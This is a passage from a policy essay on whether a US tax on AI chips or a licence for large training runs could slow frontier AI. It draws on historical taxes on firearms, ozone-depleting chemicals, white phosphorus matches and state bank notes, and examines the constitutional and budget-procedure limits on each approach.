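| 47 cents per TPP point | $14,700 | 49% | $830 |
| 47 cents per TPP point, tripling each year | $132,000 | 441% | $7,500 |

Automatic increases that fully matched algorithmic progress would soon make chips unaffordable for hospitals and universities as well as for frontier developers. The size of the increases would also depend on the estimates above. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, a charge that tripled each year would still lose three-quarters of its effect in two years. A smaller automatic increase is more realistic, but it would only slow this loss.

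Whether the decline matters depends on the tax's aim. A 25% tax leaves a developer on a fixed budget with 20% fewer chips in any year, so it keeps reducing total compute by the same proportion, but it does little to keep a particular capability expensive. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies the gains from hardware, investment and algorithms and estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 20% loss of chips sets a developer back by about five weeks, compared with the three months suggested by growth in chip sales alone. A 50% loss sets it back by less than four months. The five-week and four-month estimates assume that algorithms improve just as fast when developers have fewer chips.

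### More ordinary firms above the threshold

Cheaper chips also make a fixed threshold cover more developers. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses up about $60 million worth of chips at the earlier prices. If compute per dollar grows 1.5 times a year, that cost falls to about $8 million in five years, which a bank or a carmaker could easily afford.

Kumar and Manning expect between 45 and 148 publicly released models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. They expect between 103 and 306 above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. They assume that the world's AI computing grows about fourfold a year and that developers keep dividing it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. Their database contains only notable models, so the true numbers could be higher.

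Better algorithms are therefore a reason to lower a threshold, while cheaper compute is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler accept both reasons and say it isn't obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a threshold that rises over time, so that it covers only a few frontier systems. Barnett would lower the threshold, monitor smaller clusters and restrict some research into better algorithms.

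Whether a threshold should rise over time depends on whether the danger fades as people adapt to it. An AI that writes convincing scam emails is most harmful before banks and email providers have adapted. Regulators can later stop supervising such models and concentrate on the frontier. An AI that helps an amateur make a pandemic virus may be just as dangerous ten years later, when far more people can train one. Because a single threshold can't suit both dangers, it would be better to have a rising threshold for general-purpose models and a separate low one for models trained on biological data.

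### Moving a threshold

A legislature can let officials change the compute threshold. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can amend it as algorithms and hardware improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours this arrangement because the full Parliament doesn't have to approve each change. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, still has three months to object and can extend that period by another three. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of about 2.4 in those six months. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it, which makes the exact threshold less important.

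American officials would mostly have less freedom to adjust their rules than the Commission, though the Sanders–Casar bill provides for yearly adjustments. California's legislature would have to pass any change itself. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise thresholds but not lower them, which would spare ordinary firms but do nothing about better algorithms. US courts may also limit Congress's ability to give such powers to an agency.

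A threshold can also move without an official decision if the law ties it to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one. With Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Their median forecast is that the rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so a regulator could plan for a steady workload.

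This design suits a licence meant to slow the leaders, because it always covers them, but it works badly for a rule about lasting dangers. If someone trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶, and a new model of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would escape the rule even if it was as dangerous as one the rule had covered the month before. Developers also couldn't plan around a threshold that depended on a rival's secret run, though the regulator could deal with that by announcing the threshold each January, based on the previous year's reports.

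A threshold in effective compute would in principle adjust for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than plain training compute but much harder to measure. Under the central estimates in the first table, a 10²⁵ FLOP run two years from now could count as anything from 9 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at today's efficiency, and a developer could dispute any number in that range.

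Capability tests avoid these conversions because they measure what a model can do, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. They also make an outdated threshold less harmful if the threshold only selects models for scrutiny, as Heim and Koessler recommend. An outdated threshold then causes some unnecessary paperwork or misses a few models, and officials can correct the number at the next review. *Certified Safe* also recommends looking for a better first filter than compute.

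### Whether scarcity makes developers more efficient

A chip tax could weaken itself further by encouraging developers to find methods that need fewer chips. *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes charges or tradable permits to encourage such methods, so that smaller companies could compete and data centers would pollute less. It relies on the Porter hypothesis that environmental rules can push companies to innovate. For people who want to slow AI, such innovation would be a drawback. A developer that lost 20% of its chips could make up for the loss with methods 25% more efficient, which is about two and a half months of progress at the threefold rate.

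But the tax adds little to developers' existing incentive to use fewer chips. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on chips and finds a method that needs 10% fewer of them. Without a tax, the method saves $1 billion. With a 25% tax, it saves $1.25 billion if the developer had planned to buy the same number of chips as before. If the developer had planned to stick to its old budget, the method still saves $1 billion. A compute threshold can create a much stronger incentive near the line, since a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could avoid all of the threshold's duties by cutting compute by a tenth.

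Since 2022, American export controls have restricted Chinese developers' access to the best accelerators, a far harsher constraint than a 25% tax. *AI Cap-and-Trade* treats the Chinese company DeepSeek as a case of scarcity leading to efficiency. DeepSeek's models use a "mixture of experts", in which only some of the weights work on each token, and compress what they store about earlier text. The company trained its 2024 V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for China with slower links between chips, and designed its software around those links. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached its benchmark score with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the least of any model at that level in MIRI's data.

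The slower links clearly influenced DeepSeek's engineering, but it is much less clear that the controls made Chinese developers more efficient overall. Google researchers had built large language models with mixtures of experts years before the controls. OpenAI, which faced no such controls, trained gpt-oss-20b with about as much compute as GPT-3, and it did far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek got close to OpenAI's o1 within months largely because of ordinary software progress, which brings severalfold gains each year, perhaps with a lot of distillation. Smuggling and rented computing also made the shortage less severe than one would expect from the rules.

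A shortage of chips can also slow efficiency research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. A University of Chicago team found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists a lack of compute for experiments as something that could hold back faster progress. But researchers may have favoured methods that work best at large scale because they expected ever larger clusters, and a lasting shortage could lead them to look for methods that suit small clusters.

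For a 25% tax, these effects are probably small and could partly cancel out. A much higher tax or a long ban on large training runs would be riskier, because it would give developers a strong reason to improve small models, and any advance could spread quickly. DeepSeek published its methods and weights, so American developers with far more chips could use its efficiency improvements too.

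## Past taxes that worked like licences, from firearms to ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1934 Congress put a $200 tax on machine guns and silencers and never raised the amount, so the tax weakened over time, as a chip tax could. Congress has also taxed white phosphorus matches, paper money issued by state-chartered banks, and ozone-depleting chemicals. It intended each of these taxes to reduce use of the thing taxed, and it paired each with another control.

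### How the firearms tax became a licence

Congress passed the National Firearms Act of 1934 in response to the gang violence of Prohibition. The act covers machine guns, silencers, and rifles and shotguns with short barrels. For most of the act's history, anyone who made or transferred one of these owed a $200 tax. In 1934, $200 was worth roughly $5,000 in today's money, according to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. A new Thompson submachine gun cost about $200 that year, so the tax roughly doubled its price.

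The approval process made the tax work like a licence. To sell a silencer, for example, the owner had to apply to the agency now called the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). Under ATF's modern rules, the application listed the serial number and exact specifications. The buyer supplied fingerprints, a photograph and a home address, and sent a copy of the application to the chief local law enforcement officer, who could tell ATF about any reason to refuse. The buyer couldn't take the silencer home until ATF approved the application, which could take weeks. ATF then recorded the buyer in a central registry. Anyone who skipped these steps risked up to ten years in prison.

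ATF had to approve any buyer who met the legal conditions, and a brief from Georgetown Law (2026) describes the system as a "shall-issue licensing regime". Officials who licensed AI training would have a much harder job because they would have to judge whether the training run itself was too dangerous.

Congress used a tax because courts in 1934 took a narrow view of its power to regulate interstate commerce, which did not seem to cover a gun sale between neighbours. Attorney General Homer Cummings told a House committee that a law banning machine gun ownership might raise a constitutional question, but that a tax on machine guns would be safe.

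### Sonzinsky and Haynes

Dealers also owed an annual tax, originally $200. A dealer named Sonzinsky, convicted of not paying it, argued that Congress really meant to suppress these guns. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the tax in *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937). It reasoned that every tax discourages what it falls on and that judges shouldn't look for hidden motives behind a law that raises some revenue, even a tiny amount. The Court noted that 27 dealers had paid in 1934 and 22 in 1935, which comes to $5,400 and $4,400. It also accepted the registration rules because they helped the government collect the tax.

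The original act required people who had acquired a weapon illegally to register it, which amounted to confessing a crime. Miles Haynes, charged with possessing an unregistered sawed-off shotgun, argued that this violated his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968) the Supreme Court agreed, and held that the government couldn't convict someone on such a charge if they properly claimed that right. The defence was most useful to the people the registry was meant to catch, because registering didn't incriminate lawful owners.

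Congress fixed the act later that year. It required whoever made or transferred a weapon to register it, offered existing owners a month's amnesty, and barred prosecutors from using registration information as evidence of earlier or simultaneous offences. The Supreme Court upheld the new version in *United States v. Freed* (1971). Self-incrimination would be a problem less often for a chip registry, because most accelerators belong to companies, which have no Fifth Amendment right against it.

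### Ninety years of inflation

By 2025 inflation had reduced the tax's real value by about 96%, but buyers still had to register and wait. In 1934 the tax had been several times the price of a silencer. By 2025 it was 25% of the price of an $800 silencer, the same rate as in the earlier chip examples.

Americans had registered about 900,000 silencers by 2016. The Trace's *Major Parts of the 1934 National Firearms Act Have Been Suspended* puts the latest total at about 6.9 million, though some of those may have been registered after the tax ended. Faster online applications probably also contributed to the increase. Even so, a small fixed tax and a registry together did not keep silencers rare.

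Machine guns stayed rare. In 1986 Congress banned civilians from owning newly made ones, so private buyers have since competed for a fixed stock of older guns, which commonly sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The tax on them is still $200. Silencers went through the same registry and carried the same tax, but only machine guns, which had a hard limit on supply, became scarce. The comparison isn't perfect, because demand for the two differs, but it suggests that a chip tax would need regular increases or a separate limit to restrain AI for long.

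### A registry without a tax

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to remove silencers and short-barrelled guns from the act through a budget reconciliation bill, which may contain only budget measures. The Senate parliamentarian struck out the removal, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Florida AG Slashes Red Tape On Rifles, Shotguns* (2026). Congress therefore cut the tax on these weapons to zero from January 2026 but left registration and approval in place. The $200 tax still applies to machine guns and "destructive devices", such as grenades.

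Gun-rights groups and gun companies sued on the day President Trump signed the bill, and 15 states joined them. They argued that registration had been lawful only as a way to collect the tax, and that there was no longer any tax to collect. Judge James Wesley Hendrix of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled for them on 5 August 2026.

ATF's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) had argued that registration still helped the government collect the annual tax on dealers and manufacturers, which Congress hadn't cut. Hendrix found the evidence thin, because in 2025 ATF rejected 691 applications over problems with the annual tax, while people transferred 2,195,034 weapons, so at most 0.03% of transfers were relevant to collecting it. He also thought the argument had no limit, since if Congress imposed a $1 tax on grocers, he wrote,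 it could demand fingerprints from anyone who wanted broccoli.

The government's fallback was the power to regulate interstate commerce, which courts now read much more broadly than they did in 1934. Hendrix answered that a court must identify the power Congress actually used, and that the disputed sections mention taxes but not commerce. This part of the ruling looks more vulnerable, because the appeals court above him said in 1994 that the commerce power could also support the act. He had to dismiss that statement as unnecessary to its decision and out of date. In a letter with other states, the California Attorney General (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's description of the act as a regulatory measure for public safety, which fits poorly with the view that it is only a tax law. Giffords (2026), a group that supports gun control, argues in a similar Missouri case that Congress relied on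 both powers from the start.

Hendrix's order protects only the plaintiffs, their members and their customers. The Justice Department missed a one-week deadline to ask for a delay, according to *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement* (Lickenbrock, 2026), and later chose not to appeal. On 9 October, ATF stopped requiring approval or registration for the untaxed weapons nationwide, except for buyers in about 15 states whose own laws require the federal process (Associated Press, *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*).

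The legal question is still open. National Law Review's *ATF Stops Requiring Certain NFA Approvals and Registrations* (2026) says that ATF presented the change as a choice about enforcement and did not concede that the ruling binds it beyond the plaintiffs. A later administration could enforce the rules again, though The Trace notes that it would have to decide how to treat people who had bought unregistered weapons in the meantime. *Judge knocks down a National Firearms Act provision* (Diaz, 2026) reports that suits in Missouri and Kentucky were pending in August. In the Missouri case, Georgetown Law argues that the 2025 amendments are severable. If so, a court might strike down the tax cut and keep the registry.

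A chip registry that depended on a chip tax would be exposed to the same attack. Repealing the registry would normally take 60 Senate votes, but opponents could set the tax to zero in a budget bill with 51 and then ask a court to strike down the registry. Congress could reduce this risk by stating in the law that the registry also rests on its power to regulate commerce, a plausible claim for chips that cross national borders before anyone uses them. A token tax might also have been enough to save the firearms registry. One class of weapons, which includes pen guns, carried a transfer tax of only $5 for decades.

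### The tax on ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap and useful. They cooled refrigerators and cars, puffed up plastic foam and cleaned circuit boards. High in the atmosphere they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit them. In 1989 Congress added an excise, which began in January 1990:

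tax = pounds of chemical × base rate × ozone-depletion factor.

The factor compares the damage from a pound of the chemical with the damage from a pound of CFC-11. It is 1 for the common refrigerant CFC-12, 0.8 for the solvent CFC-113, and 10 for the fire suppressant halon-1301.

| Year | CFC-12, per pound (equal to the base rate) | CFC-113, per pound | Halon-1301, per pound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
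| 1990 | $1.37 | $1.10 | Exempt |
| 1991 | $1.37 | $1.10 | About $0.25 |
| 1992 | $1.67 | $1.34 | About $0.25 |
| 1993 | $3.35 | $2.68 | About $0.25 |
| 1994 | $4.35 | $3.48 | $43.50 |
| 1995 | $5.35 | $4.28 | $53.50 |

Congress taxed halons lightly at first because fire protection had few good substitutes. In 1992 it raised the base rate planned for 1993 from $2.65, the figure in the 1989 law, to $3.35. Since 1995 the base rate has risen by 45 cents every year without another vote, reaching $19.30 in 2026.

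The tax immediately more than doubled the price of CFC-12, which had cost less than a dollar a pound. A proportionate tax on a $30,000 accelerator would be over $41,000 in the first year and over $160,000 in the sixth. A 25% chip tax is much smaller, so nobody should expect it to have similar effects.

The formula resembles a charge per TPP point, because both scale the tax to what the product can do. But a FLOP gets more useful every year as algorithms improve, while a pound of CFC-12 destroyed as much ozone in 1995 as in 1990. The CFC tax's base rate rose about fourfold in five years. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 243-fold over the same period, so a chip tax that rose as steeply as the CFC tax would still fall far behind algorithmic progress.

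### Existing stocks and imported products

Congress also taxed floor stocks, so that companies could not escape the new tax by filling their warehouses in December 1989. Anyone other than the maker or importer who held more than 400 pounds of the chemicals on 1 January 1990, for sale or for use in manufacturing, owed the tax on them. When the rate went up, holders owed the difference.

A chip tax could copy this for unsold accelerators at distributors and server assemblers. But the chemical tax did not cover CFCs already inside people's refrigerators, so a direct copy would not cover chips already running in data centers. Taxing those chips too would be a much bigger step. At $7,500 per H100-equivalent, the New Carlisle data center would owe about $5.3 billion on the day the tax began.

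Imports were harder to tax because a product could be made with CFCs without containing any. A foreign computer maker, for example, might have washed the circuit boards in CFC-113. Congress taxed such products by the weight of the chemical used to make them. The Treasury published a table of typical weights, and importers could submit their own figures. If neither was available, the tax was 1% of the product's value.

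The AI counterpart would be a tax on models trained abroad with untaxed chips. At the earlier figures, a foreign developer that sold Americans access to a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would owe $150 million. Officials could assume a high default for developers that refused to disclose their training compute. This tax would be harder to collect than the one on computers, because a model's answers don't pass through a port as computers do.

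### What the tax did and what the limit did

From 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency limited how much of the ozone-depleting chemicals each company could make or import. It gave companies free allowances based on how much they had made or imported in 1986, and let them trade the allowances. Only five American companies made CFCs. The limits tightened over time, and production for nearly all uses ended in 1996.

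When a tax and a limit cover the same product, usually only one of them determines how much people use. Suppose a pound of CFC costs $0.70 to make, and buyers would pay $1.50 a pound for the total amount the limit allows. Without a tax, producers charge $1.50 and keep $0.80. A tax of $0.50 leaves the price at $1.50 and cuts what producers keep to $0.30, so it raises money without reducing use. A tax of $1.37 pushes the price to at least $2.07. Buyers then want less than the limit allows, so the limit has no effect until it tightens.

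Congress had both effects in mind, since the free allowances promised producers large windfall profits. The evidence suggests that the tax reduced consumption as well as capturing these profits. American consumption of the main CFCs fell by roughly a third in 1990, to well below the legal limit. Robert Stavins, an environmental economist at Harvard, concluded in *Experience with Market-Based Environmental Policy Instruments* (2003) that the tax, rather than the legal limit, may have become the binding constraint.

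The tax's effect on CFC use is uncertain because companies had other reasons to cut back. They knew by mid-1990 that governments planned to end CFC production by 2000, and DuPont, the largest producer, had already promised to stop. A manufacturer designing a new refrigerator therefore had good reason to avoid CFCs regardless of the tax. The European Community, which had no such tax, also cut its consumption sharply in these years. The tax probably sped up the early reductions, but the limit guaranteed that production would end.

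Chips have no legal production limit, but factory capacity can act like one. Suppose factories can make 5 million accelerators this year and buyers would buy them all at $30,000 each. If every country imposed a 25% tax, Nvidia could cut its pre-tax price to $24,000, buyers would still pay $30,000, and all 5 million chips would sell. If only the United States imposed the tax, Nvidia could send some chips to other countries instead. Either way, the tax would do little to reduce the world's supply of computing power in a year of shortage.

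### Smuggled refrigerant

By the mid-1990s, tens of millions of American cars still had air conditioners that used CFC-12. Russia and several developing countries were still producing it cheaply, and smugglers brought it in through ports such as Miami, where customs officials reportedly ranked it second only to illegal drugs by value. At its peak, smuggling reached an estimated 10,000 metric tons or so a year. The tax on that amount would have been nearly $120 million at the 1995 rate.

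Much of this trade relied on false paperwork. Smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, which the rules treated more leniently, or declared that shipments were passing through the United States to another country and then sold them there illegally. A chip tax that exempted certain uses and gave refunds for exports would encourage similar false declarations.

It is hard to say how much of the smuggling the tax caused, because smugglers before 1996 also avoided the need for an allowance, and the ban on production kept prices high after that. The customers also differed from those of an AI chip smuggler. A repair shop could buy a 30-pound cylinder for cash and use it up within weeks, whereas a frontier developer would need tens of thousands of accelerators and would have to keep them for years in a building that inspectors could visit. Smuggling would therefore threaten a chip tax mainly among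 small buyers, who matter least to frontier AI.

### White phosphorus matches

Match factories used white phosphorus because it lit easily on any rough surface. Its fumes could rot workers' jawbones, a disease called phossy jaw. Several European countries banned these matches under a 1906 treaty. Congress doubted that it could regulate conditions inside factories, so in 1912 it taxed the matches at two cents per hundred, which was more than they usually sold for. It also banned imports and exports. The tax took effect in July 1913 and ended production, so it raised almost no revenue, as Congress intended.

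The tax succeeded quickly because matches made with phosphorus sesquisulfide worked nearly as well as white phosphorus ones and didn't cause the disease. The Diamond Match Company held the American patent and gave it up in 1911, after President Taft asked it to, so its competitors could switch too. Only about 15 factories had to change their recipe, and a chemist could check a match for white phosphorus with a simple test.

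### State bank notes

Before the Civil War, most American paper money came from private banks with state charters. In 1863 Congress created federally chartered national banks, which could issue a uniform currency backed by government bonds, but many state banks preferred to keep their state charters. In 1865 Congress imposed a 10% tax on state bank notes that any bank paid out after July 1866. A bank that lent out $1,000 in such notes would owe $100, more than it could expect to earn on most loans. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869).

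State bank notes in circulation fell from about $143 million in 1865 to about $4 million in 1867. Most of the banks took federal charters, and the number of national banks rose from 467 in 1864 to 1,634 in 1866. The tax pushed these banks to get a licence that limited how they could issue notes. Congress had capped the total of national bank notes at $300 million and required each bank to deposit bonds to back its own notes.

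But the state banks recovered by lending through accounts on which customers could write cheques, avoiding the tax because they issued no notes. By the early 1890s there were more state banks than national ones. The tax had eliminated state bank notes but failed to keep banking under federal charters. A chip tax could fail in a similar way if developers reached the same capabilities with better algorithms or with computing rented abroad.

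### Substitutes

| Tax | Main payers | Substitutes | What officials count | Limit beside the tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firearms, 1934 | Many thousands of owners and dealers | Ordinary rifles and handguns | Individual weapons | None, except for machine guns since 1986 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1989 | Five CFC producers, plus importers | Varied by use; good for most by the mid-1990s | Pounds of each chemical | Tradable allowances, then an end to production |
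| Matches, 1912 | About 15 factories | Sesquisulfide matches | Matches | Bans on imports and exports |
| State bank notes, 1865 | Well over a thousand banks | National bank notes, later cheques | Face value of notes paid out | Cap on national bank notes |
| AI chips (proposed) | A few designers and perhaps hundreds of importers | Better algorithms, smaller models, chips abroad | Chips or TPP points | No general limit in the United States |

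A flat chip tax compares well with all of these taxes in its number of payers and ease of measurement. Counting accelerators is no harder than weighing CFCs, and much easier than tracking millions of silencers.

The main difference between these taxes and a chip tax is in the substitutes available. The match and CFC taxes worked by moving people to products that did the same job with less harm, such as CFC-free refrigerators. A developer that responds to a chip tax with a more efficient algorithm still ends up with a powerful model, and so with most of the risk the tax was meant to reduce. If the worry is what the model can do, there may be no safe substitute that does the same job.

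These successes are therefore weak evidence that a chip tax would slow dangerous AI, though they are good evidence that Congress can eliminate a particular input. They offer more support to people who mainly want to slow data center construction. The firearms case is closer to frontier AI, because people wanted silencers and machine guns for the same abilities that worried Congress, and no harmless product could fully replace them. In that case, the fixed tax became less effective over time, while the hard limit continued to work.

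## Whether a chip tax or a licence would survive in US law

The Supreme Court upheld the firearms tax although it raised only a few thousand dollars a year from dealers. A 25% chip tax would raise tens of billions, so its defenders could easily show that it was a real tax. A training licence would rest on Congress's power over interstate commerce and face more kinds of lawsuit, but it would be harder to repeal.

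### Taxes and penalties

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, including through taxes meant to change behaviour. Chief Justice Roberts repeated this in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), where he also called raising revenue the defining feature of a tax. But the Supreme Court has sometimes ruled that a charge Congress called a tax was a punishment.

In 1919 Congress imposed a 10% tax on the yearly profits of companies that employed children below certain ages. Drexel Furniture owed about $6,300 for employing one boy under 14. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922) because three features made it look like a penalty. A company owed a tenth of its profits whether it employed one child for a day or 500 all year. It owed nothing if it hadn't known the child was too young. Labor Department officials, as well as tax collectors,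 could inspect its factories.

The Court looked for the same features in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), a case about the payment that the Affordable Care Act required from people without health insurance. Congress had labelled the payment a penalty, but the Court upheld it as a tax by five votes to four. It reasoned that most people would owe far less than the price of insurance, that the payment didn't depend on their intentions, and that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would collect it with their income tax. The Court didn't decide how high a tax could go before it became a punishment.

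A $7,500 tax on every $30,000 chip should easily count as a tax rather than a penalty. The amount owed rises with the number of chips, the buyer's intentions don't matter, and ordinary tax and customs officials would collect it. A court would almost certainly call it a penalty to charge a developer $6 billion for knowingly training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP without approval. That is a hundred times what the chips for such a run cost, the charge would be the same however far the developer went over the threshold, and safety officials would decide who owed it. The progressive tax on training is closer to the chip tax, because it rises with each run's compute and doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

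This distinction matters less than it did in 1922. Congress had tried to tax child labour because the Court had struck down a more direct ban in 1918. Courts now read the commerce power so broadly that Congress could probably impose the $6 billion charge openly as a fine. But Congress couldn't pass a fine on training as part of a budget bill, and a developer could challenge the fine without paying it first.

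### Taxing sales and taxing ownership

Excises must be geographically uniform across the United States. Congress may therefore tax fast chips more than slow ones, but a lower rate for data centers in Texas would invite a lawsuit. A regional exemption can still survive if Congress has a good reason for it. In *United States v. Ptasynski* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an exemption for oil from the far north of Alaska, where drilling costs more.

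An annual tax on owning chips is riskier. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and the Supreme Court has treated taxes on personal property as direct. Suppose an ownership tax had to raise $10 billion. Vermont has about 0.2% of Americans, so its chip owners would owe about $20 million, or $20,000 per chip if they had 1,000 chips. Virginia has about 2.6%, so its chip owners would owe about $260 million, or $260 per chip if they had a million.

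Defenders of an ownership tax could cite *Hylton v. United States* (1796), in which the Court upheld a yearly tax on carriages that was not apportioned among the states by population. But Congress can avoid the dispute over apportionment by taxing sales, imports or computing time instead. A one-time tax on chips already running in data centers would carry the same legal risk as an annual tax.

### The 15% payment and the 25% tariff

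The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court enforces this strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a tax on insurance premiums for goods being shipped abroad, even though the goods themselves were not taxed. A general chip excise would avoid this problem if it exempted exports.

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China. The Tax Policy Center considers this effectively an export tax. President Trump said he had asked for 20% in return for his approval. The Commerce Department issued the export licences two days after he and Nvidia's chief executive settled on 15%. The Tax Policy Center doubts that the payment can be called voluntary if the companies couldn't get the licences without it.

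The government would also struggle to defend the payment as a fee for its services. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo, which was a poor measure of what the port had provided. A share of Nvidia's revenue is a similarly poor measure of what the government provides. Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* adds that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 prohibits fees for export licence applications.

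The government might have a better defence for chips that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in China. Those chips are never exported from an American state, so the export clause may not protect them. But under the later 25% tariff, the chips enter the United States before they go to China, so the government loses that defence.

The 25% charge is formally an import duty, and the Constitution doesn't require Congress to refund duties when goods are re-exported. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* describes the tariff as the means of implementing the fee in the administration's chip arrangement. The tariff's weak point is its exemptions for domestic use. If importers owe nothing on chips that stay in American data centers but 25% on chips that go to China, the tax depends on export. A court that looked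 past the label, as the Supreme Court did in the IBM case, could well strike it down. The government could reply that some domestic buyers owe the tariff too, such as a private hospital that fits none of the exemptions.

Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, says testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, supports the critics. By Meeks's account, Trump first demanded half of Nvidia's profits from H200 sales to China, Teter objected, and the administration then designed the import route to get around the Constitution. This is an opponent's summary, but documents confirming it would help a challenger. Representative Richard Neal and Senator Ron Wyden have asked the Commerce Department to preserve its records, according to Mint's *US Democrats probe Nvidia’s China chip sales deal with Trump admin*.

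A court can rule only if someone with a financial stake brings a case. Nvidia wanted permission to make these sales and has since halted them, so it has little reason to sue.

### Paying first and suing later

The Anti-Injunction Act of 1867 bars most lawsuits that would stop the government from collecting a tax. A company normally has to pay, ask the IRS for a refund and sue if it doesn't get one. With an excise tax, it usually has to pay on only one item, so a chipmaker could pay $7,500 on one accelerator and sue to recover it. The government could keep demanding the tax on the others in the meantime.

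In *CIC Services v. IRS* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously let a company challenge a tax reporting rule without first breaking it and paying the penalty. Chip owners might therefore be able to challenge a registry, or the records that a progressive tax would require, as soon as the government issued the rules.

Tariff cases go to the Court of International Trade, and importers normally pay the tariff while their case is pending. Customs typically takes 314 days to calculate the final amount owed on a shipment, and the importer then has 180 days to protest, according to The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026).

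The government can owe very large refunds if a court strikes down a tariff. After the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs in February 2026, the government estimated that it owed about $166 billion to more than 330,000 importers. By late October, customs had validated almost $138 billion of refunds, though not necessarily paid them, according to National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds*. The government is still arguing on appeal that the refund order shouldn't cover importers who never sued.

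The prospect of a refund would weaken a chip tax even while the government was collecting it. A company that saw a 50% chance of getting its $7,500 back would treat the tax as costing about $3,750, plus the cost of waiting for the refund. It would therefore buy more chips than if the tax were legally secure.

### A tariff without a new law

The tariffs that the Court struck down relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. Trump used it to tax goods from every trading partner, and at one point the total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145%. Six of the nine justices held that a power to regulate imports doesn't include a power to tax them. Roberts gave the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can regulate the trading of securities but can't tax it. By the same reasoning, an agency authorized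 to regulate AI training couldn't impose a chip tax unless Congress expressly allowed it. Endean's *Delegations of the Taxing Power* describes the difference between the taxing and commerce powers as the background to the whole case.

The chip tariff of January 2026 is legally safer because it relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which requires the Commerce Department to first investigate and find that imports threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that Section 232 allows licence fees on imports, and it left that decision standing in February 2026. MLT Aikins' *Who Holds The Power?* (2026) notes that courts have generally deferred to presidents under Section 232, and that tariffs under it have no fixed end date.

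Other tariff laws are less useful. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, for example, allows a tariff of at most 15%, for up to 150 days. Trump used it for a worldwide tariff on the day he lost in the Supreme Court. The trade court ruled that tariff unlawful in May but ordered refunds only for the three importers that had sued. An appeals court has put the ruling on hold.

A president could probably widen the Section 232 tariff to cover most imported accelerators. The tariff would not apply to chips that TSMC makes in Arizona for American buyers. The president would also have to justify it by showing that the imports themselves threaten national security, so admitting that the aim was to slow American developers would make the tariff easier to challenge.

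### What can pass with a simple majority

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Budget reconciliation avoids this requirement by limiting debate to 20 hours. But the Byrd rule excludes provisions that don't affect the budget or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to their policy. The Senate parliamentarian advises on which provisions break the rule, and keeping one that does takes 60 votes.

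Even a large budget effect can count as incidental under the Senate's Byrd rule. In 2021 the parliamentarian advised that a $15 minimum wage, which Democrats wanted to include in a reconciliation bill, broke the rule, although the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that it would increase deficits by $54 billion over ten years.

A chip tax should qualify, because its main legal effect is to raise money. Congress could probably also require companies to list chip serial numbers on their tax returns, since officials need them to check what each company owes. A training licence would almost certainly fail. If eight developers each paid $1 million for one, the $8 million raised would be trivial compared with the government's power to stop a training run worth billions. A reporting duty would raise no money.

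Congress can sometimes turn a rule into a condition on federal funding or tax benefits. In 2025 Senate Republicans rewrote a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation as a condition on federal broadband funding. The parliamentarian allowed the condition, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, Broadband Breakfast reports. A future Congress might deny a tax credit to developers that trained without a licence, but a developer that could do without the credit could ignore the condition.

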